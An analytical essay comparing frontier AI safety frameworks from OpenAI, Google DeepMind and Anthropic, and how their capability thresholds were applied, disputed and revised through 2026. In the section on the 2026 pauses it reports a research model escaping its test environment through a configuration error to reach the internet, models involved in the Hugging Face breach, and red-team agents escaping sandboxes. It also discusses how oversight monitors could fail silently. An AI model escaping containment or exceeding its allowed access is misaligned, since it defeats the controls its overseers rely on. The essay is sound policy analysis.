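### What the current policies require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds in each. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI commits not to release a High model without adequate safeguards, and a Critical model needs them during development too. OpenAI (2026) has since added a document for Californian and European law, but says the Preparedness Framework remains its foundation.

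Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra protection. It also adds Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. Google DeepMind (2025) says that it runs early-warning tests and applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. In August 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the early-warning threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, which is below the critical level.

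Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, relies more on publication. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of planned safeguards and regular Risk Reports on its models, and outside reviewers examine some of the reports. The policy still has capability thresholds, but crossing one does not generally oblige Anthropic to stop if its safeguards are not ready.

### The record so far

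| Threshold | Date | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule it out for Claude Opus 4 | Tighter security against theft of the model, classifiers to block weapons questions |
| OpenAI: High, biology and chemistry | July 2025 | No definitive proof for ChatGPT agent, treated as High as a precaution | Extra safeguards at release |
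| OpenAI: High, cybersecurity | February 2026 | No definitive proof for GPT-5.3-Codex, treated as High as a precaution | Trained refusals, classifiers, account monitoring |
| OpenAI: Critical, cybersecurity | Possible on 7 August 2026, declared on 1 September | GPT-6 Astra broke into well-protected software in tests | Some work paused, more monitoring, restricted access |
| Anthropic: helping to make novel chemical or biological weapons | Not declared reached | – | – |
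| Anthropic: AI doubles the speed of AI progress | Not declared reached | Estimates close to 2 | – |

These thresholds do trigger responses, mostly before anyone has proved that a model is dangerous. Acting as a precaution in this way amounts to using a much lower threshold. Meta's 95% threshold treats a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss, while a 5% threshold would treat a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The standard "We cannot rule it out" doesn't specify a probability, but it is presumably closer to 5%.

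OpenAI tightened its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, before it had confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor all of the model's work as an agent. By 1 September it had enough evidence to declare the threshold reached. If OpenAI had waited for that evidence, it would have spent more than three weeks developing a Critical model under the rules for a High one.

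OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests in tests designed to get around its training, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities at first. It judged that these safeguards reduced the risk enough and began releasing the model two days later. The threshold therefore delayed and restricted Astra, but OpenAI, which wanted to sell the model, also decided when the safeguards were good enough.

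OpenAI also runs monitors that can stop Astra if it does something unauthorised, and hopes that future models will behave so well that "these safeguards are never triggered". That would be an excellent result if the monitors were working, but broken monitors would also record no interventions.

### When the tests run out

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, so the test could not measure the full extent of its ability. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI also asked experts to try Astra against a well-protected browser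 and operating system, and Astra produced working attacks on both.

Anthropic (2026) described a similar difficulty in biology. Its models passed the quick tests, so the tests could no longer support a claim that the risk was low, though passing them wasn't enough to show that it was high. Laboratory trials with people might settle the question, but more capable models are available by the time the trials finish.

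If a company acts only on proof of danger, an uninformative test will never trigger its safeguards, however capable its models become. If it instead applies safeguards unless it can show that a model is safe, every new model will get them once the test is too easy. The second policy is better when missing a dangerous model could lead to an epidemic, but the threshold then no longer distinguishes between models, and some harmless ones will carry expensive safeguards.

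### When the wording leaves room for judgement

OpenAI's definition of Critical includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, but nobody has specified how many systems count as "many." The expert tests that OpenAI described involved one browser and one operating system, so it could have argued that Astra had not reached the threshold. OpenAI interpreted the vague wording in favor of activating the safeguard, but another company, or OpenAI in a worse year, could use the same wording to avoid doing so.

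Anthropic's threshold for AI research looks much more precise. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that it has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its models' capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the reason. By the time it gets there, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens within its own AI development, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

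In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below the twofold threshold. Anthropic was less certain in a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate there was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a figure of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

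METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Rodriguez reports that METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thinks the results show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a public share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

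The measurements are too imprecise to distinguish 1.9 from 2. If we read the interval loosely as a statement of probability, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. Under the formula for the threshold that minimizes expected harm, waiting is right only if declaring too early is at least two-thirds as bad as declaring too late. That is hard to believe, because the main consequences of an early warning are better security and monitoring. In May 2025 Anthropic responded to a similar uncertainty about weapons by activating its safeguards.

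Anthropic's best defence is that the threshold concerns overall progress, while METR measured well-specified tasks, which are easier to speed up than research as a whole. Outsiders are poorly placed to judge this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. That is a reasonable ground for withholding the methods. He promised a further report on where Anthropic stands against its policy.

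Google DeepMind's policy also leaves a lot to judgement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the policy, welcomes its new tracked levels but criticises it for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

### When the policy changes first

A company can also change a threshold, or the promised response, before a model reaches that threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that general commitment. Anthropic would still delay development in some circumstances, but only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

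Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, because tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed them. Governments had been slow to act. Some protections planned for the highest levels, such as security against the most capable states, might be impossible for a company to achieve alone. And if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of AI development.

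The biology tests and the dispute over 1.9 show real ambiguity, but ambiguity is a better argument for precaution than for dropping the pause. The argument about competitors is stronger. A pause by one company in a close race may do little to delay a dangerous model, and it would leave that company with less influence over how others build theirs. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. A commitment to pause matters most when pausing would set the company back, and if the company removes the commitment as that point approaches, it was never likely to lead to a pause.

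In Anthropic's favour, it announced the change instead of ignoring the old rule when the time came. According to its published log, it later gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The Risk Reports also gave METR a specific public claim to dispute. Outsiders can now see more about the thresholds, though they no longer have the assurance that crossing one would stop anything.

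OpenAI's revision of April 2025 had a similar effect in one area. Its original framework had thresholds for persuasion, a model's ability to change people's beliefs. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of the framework and left it to other policies, such as limits on political campaigning, so the framework no longer has a persuasion threshold for a model to reach. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

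### What caused the pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused parts of its work several times between July and September 2026. Many of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt tasks and strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward.

| When | What OpenAI paused | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| July | Runs in research clusters that could execute code or use internet tools | The Hugging Face incident |
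| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The incident, and signs that Astra might be Critical |
| From 7 August | Astra work that did not meet new security rules | Astra might be Critical |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | The incident, and signs that Astra might be Critical |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of the most capable models | A research model reached the internet |

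Only the pause of 7 August clearly followed from a written threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the overall slowdown to both causes, but in September OpenAI described the two-week pause as a response to the incident. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) also attributes that pause to a model that escaped its test environment. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the September pause came after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

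The Preparedness Framework did not require OpenAI to pause anything in July. Astra took no part in the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model above High, a level that restricts release but not development. So under the policy, the models that broke into another company's systems counted as safe enough to train and test under ordinary controls. They had arguably already met the second definition of Critical, carrying out a novel attack on a well-protected target from only a general goal, though it is again a matter of judgement whether Hugging Face was such a target and whether the attack was novel enough. But if the threshold was supposed to bring in strict controls before models could carry out attacks like this one, it was too high. OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since it said in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework.

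The pauses were useful even though incidents caused most of them. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their restricted environments and reached the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training after 11 days. But relying on incidents means somebody has to suffer one first, and the next might be much worse than a data breach.

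Later delays did not depend on a single incident or a declared threshold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in the initial training of its next model. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said no specific incident or concern had caused it. The announcement came less than four weeks after METR's findings about the speed of Anthropic's research, so the twofold threshold may have influenced the decision without ever being triggered.

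### Fixed thresholds or discretion

The delays of autumn 2026 are the best evidence for discretion. Nobody had written a rule for a research model that gets online through a configuration error, but OpenAI stopped anyway. Amodei could choose a six-week delay and extend it if he was not satisfied by January. Fixed rules work badly for events their writers did not foresee, as the World Bank's pandemic insurance did for an Ebola outbreak in one country.

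But managers with discretion can also decide to carry on, and the public will seldom hear about it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and argues that by racing to build advanced AI, the company encourages others to race too. If he is right, relying on the judgement of the more careful companies is not enough. A threshold written in advance at least lets employees and outsiders show when a company should have acted.

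Amodei's November essay calls for legal thresholds that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This is more consistent with Anthropic's February revision than it looks, because Anthropic's main objection to a fixed pause was that competitors would carry on, and a law would bind them too, at least within one country. He also wants government agencies or licensed organisations to test models, so that the company that built a model would no longer decide whether it had crossed a threshold. That would address the dispute over Anthropic's factor of 2 better than a more exact number would.

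Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits within hours of Amodei's essay. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before any of its models exceeded a set capability level, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman argue that common standards would remove the competitive penalty for taking more precautions. They do not settle how the limits would be enforced or what part governments might play.

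They would base the limits on perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th word (or piece of a word) that actually comes next, its perplexity over $N$ of them is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. Unlike ExploitBench, where scores cannot exceed 100%, perplexity can keep measuring progress, and it falls fairly steadily as models improve. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that different companies' figures are hard to compare and do not capture gains from techniques like step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at breaking into computers while its perplexity stayed the same, just as a company's shares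 could collapse in 2010 without moving the Dow. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so nobody outside the company can check them.
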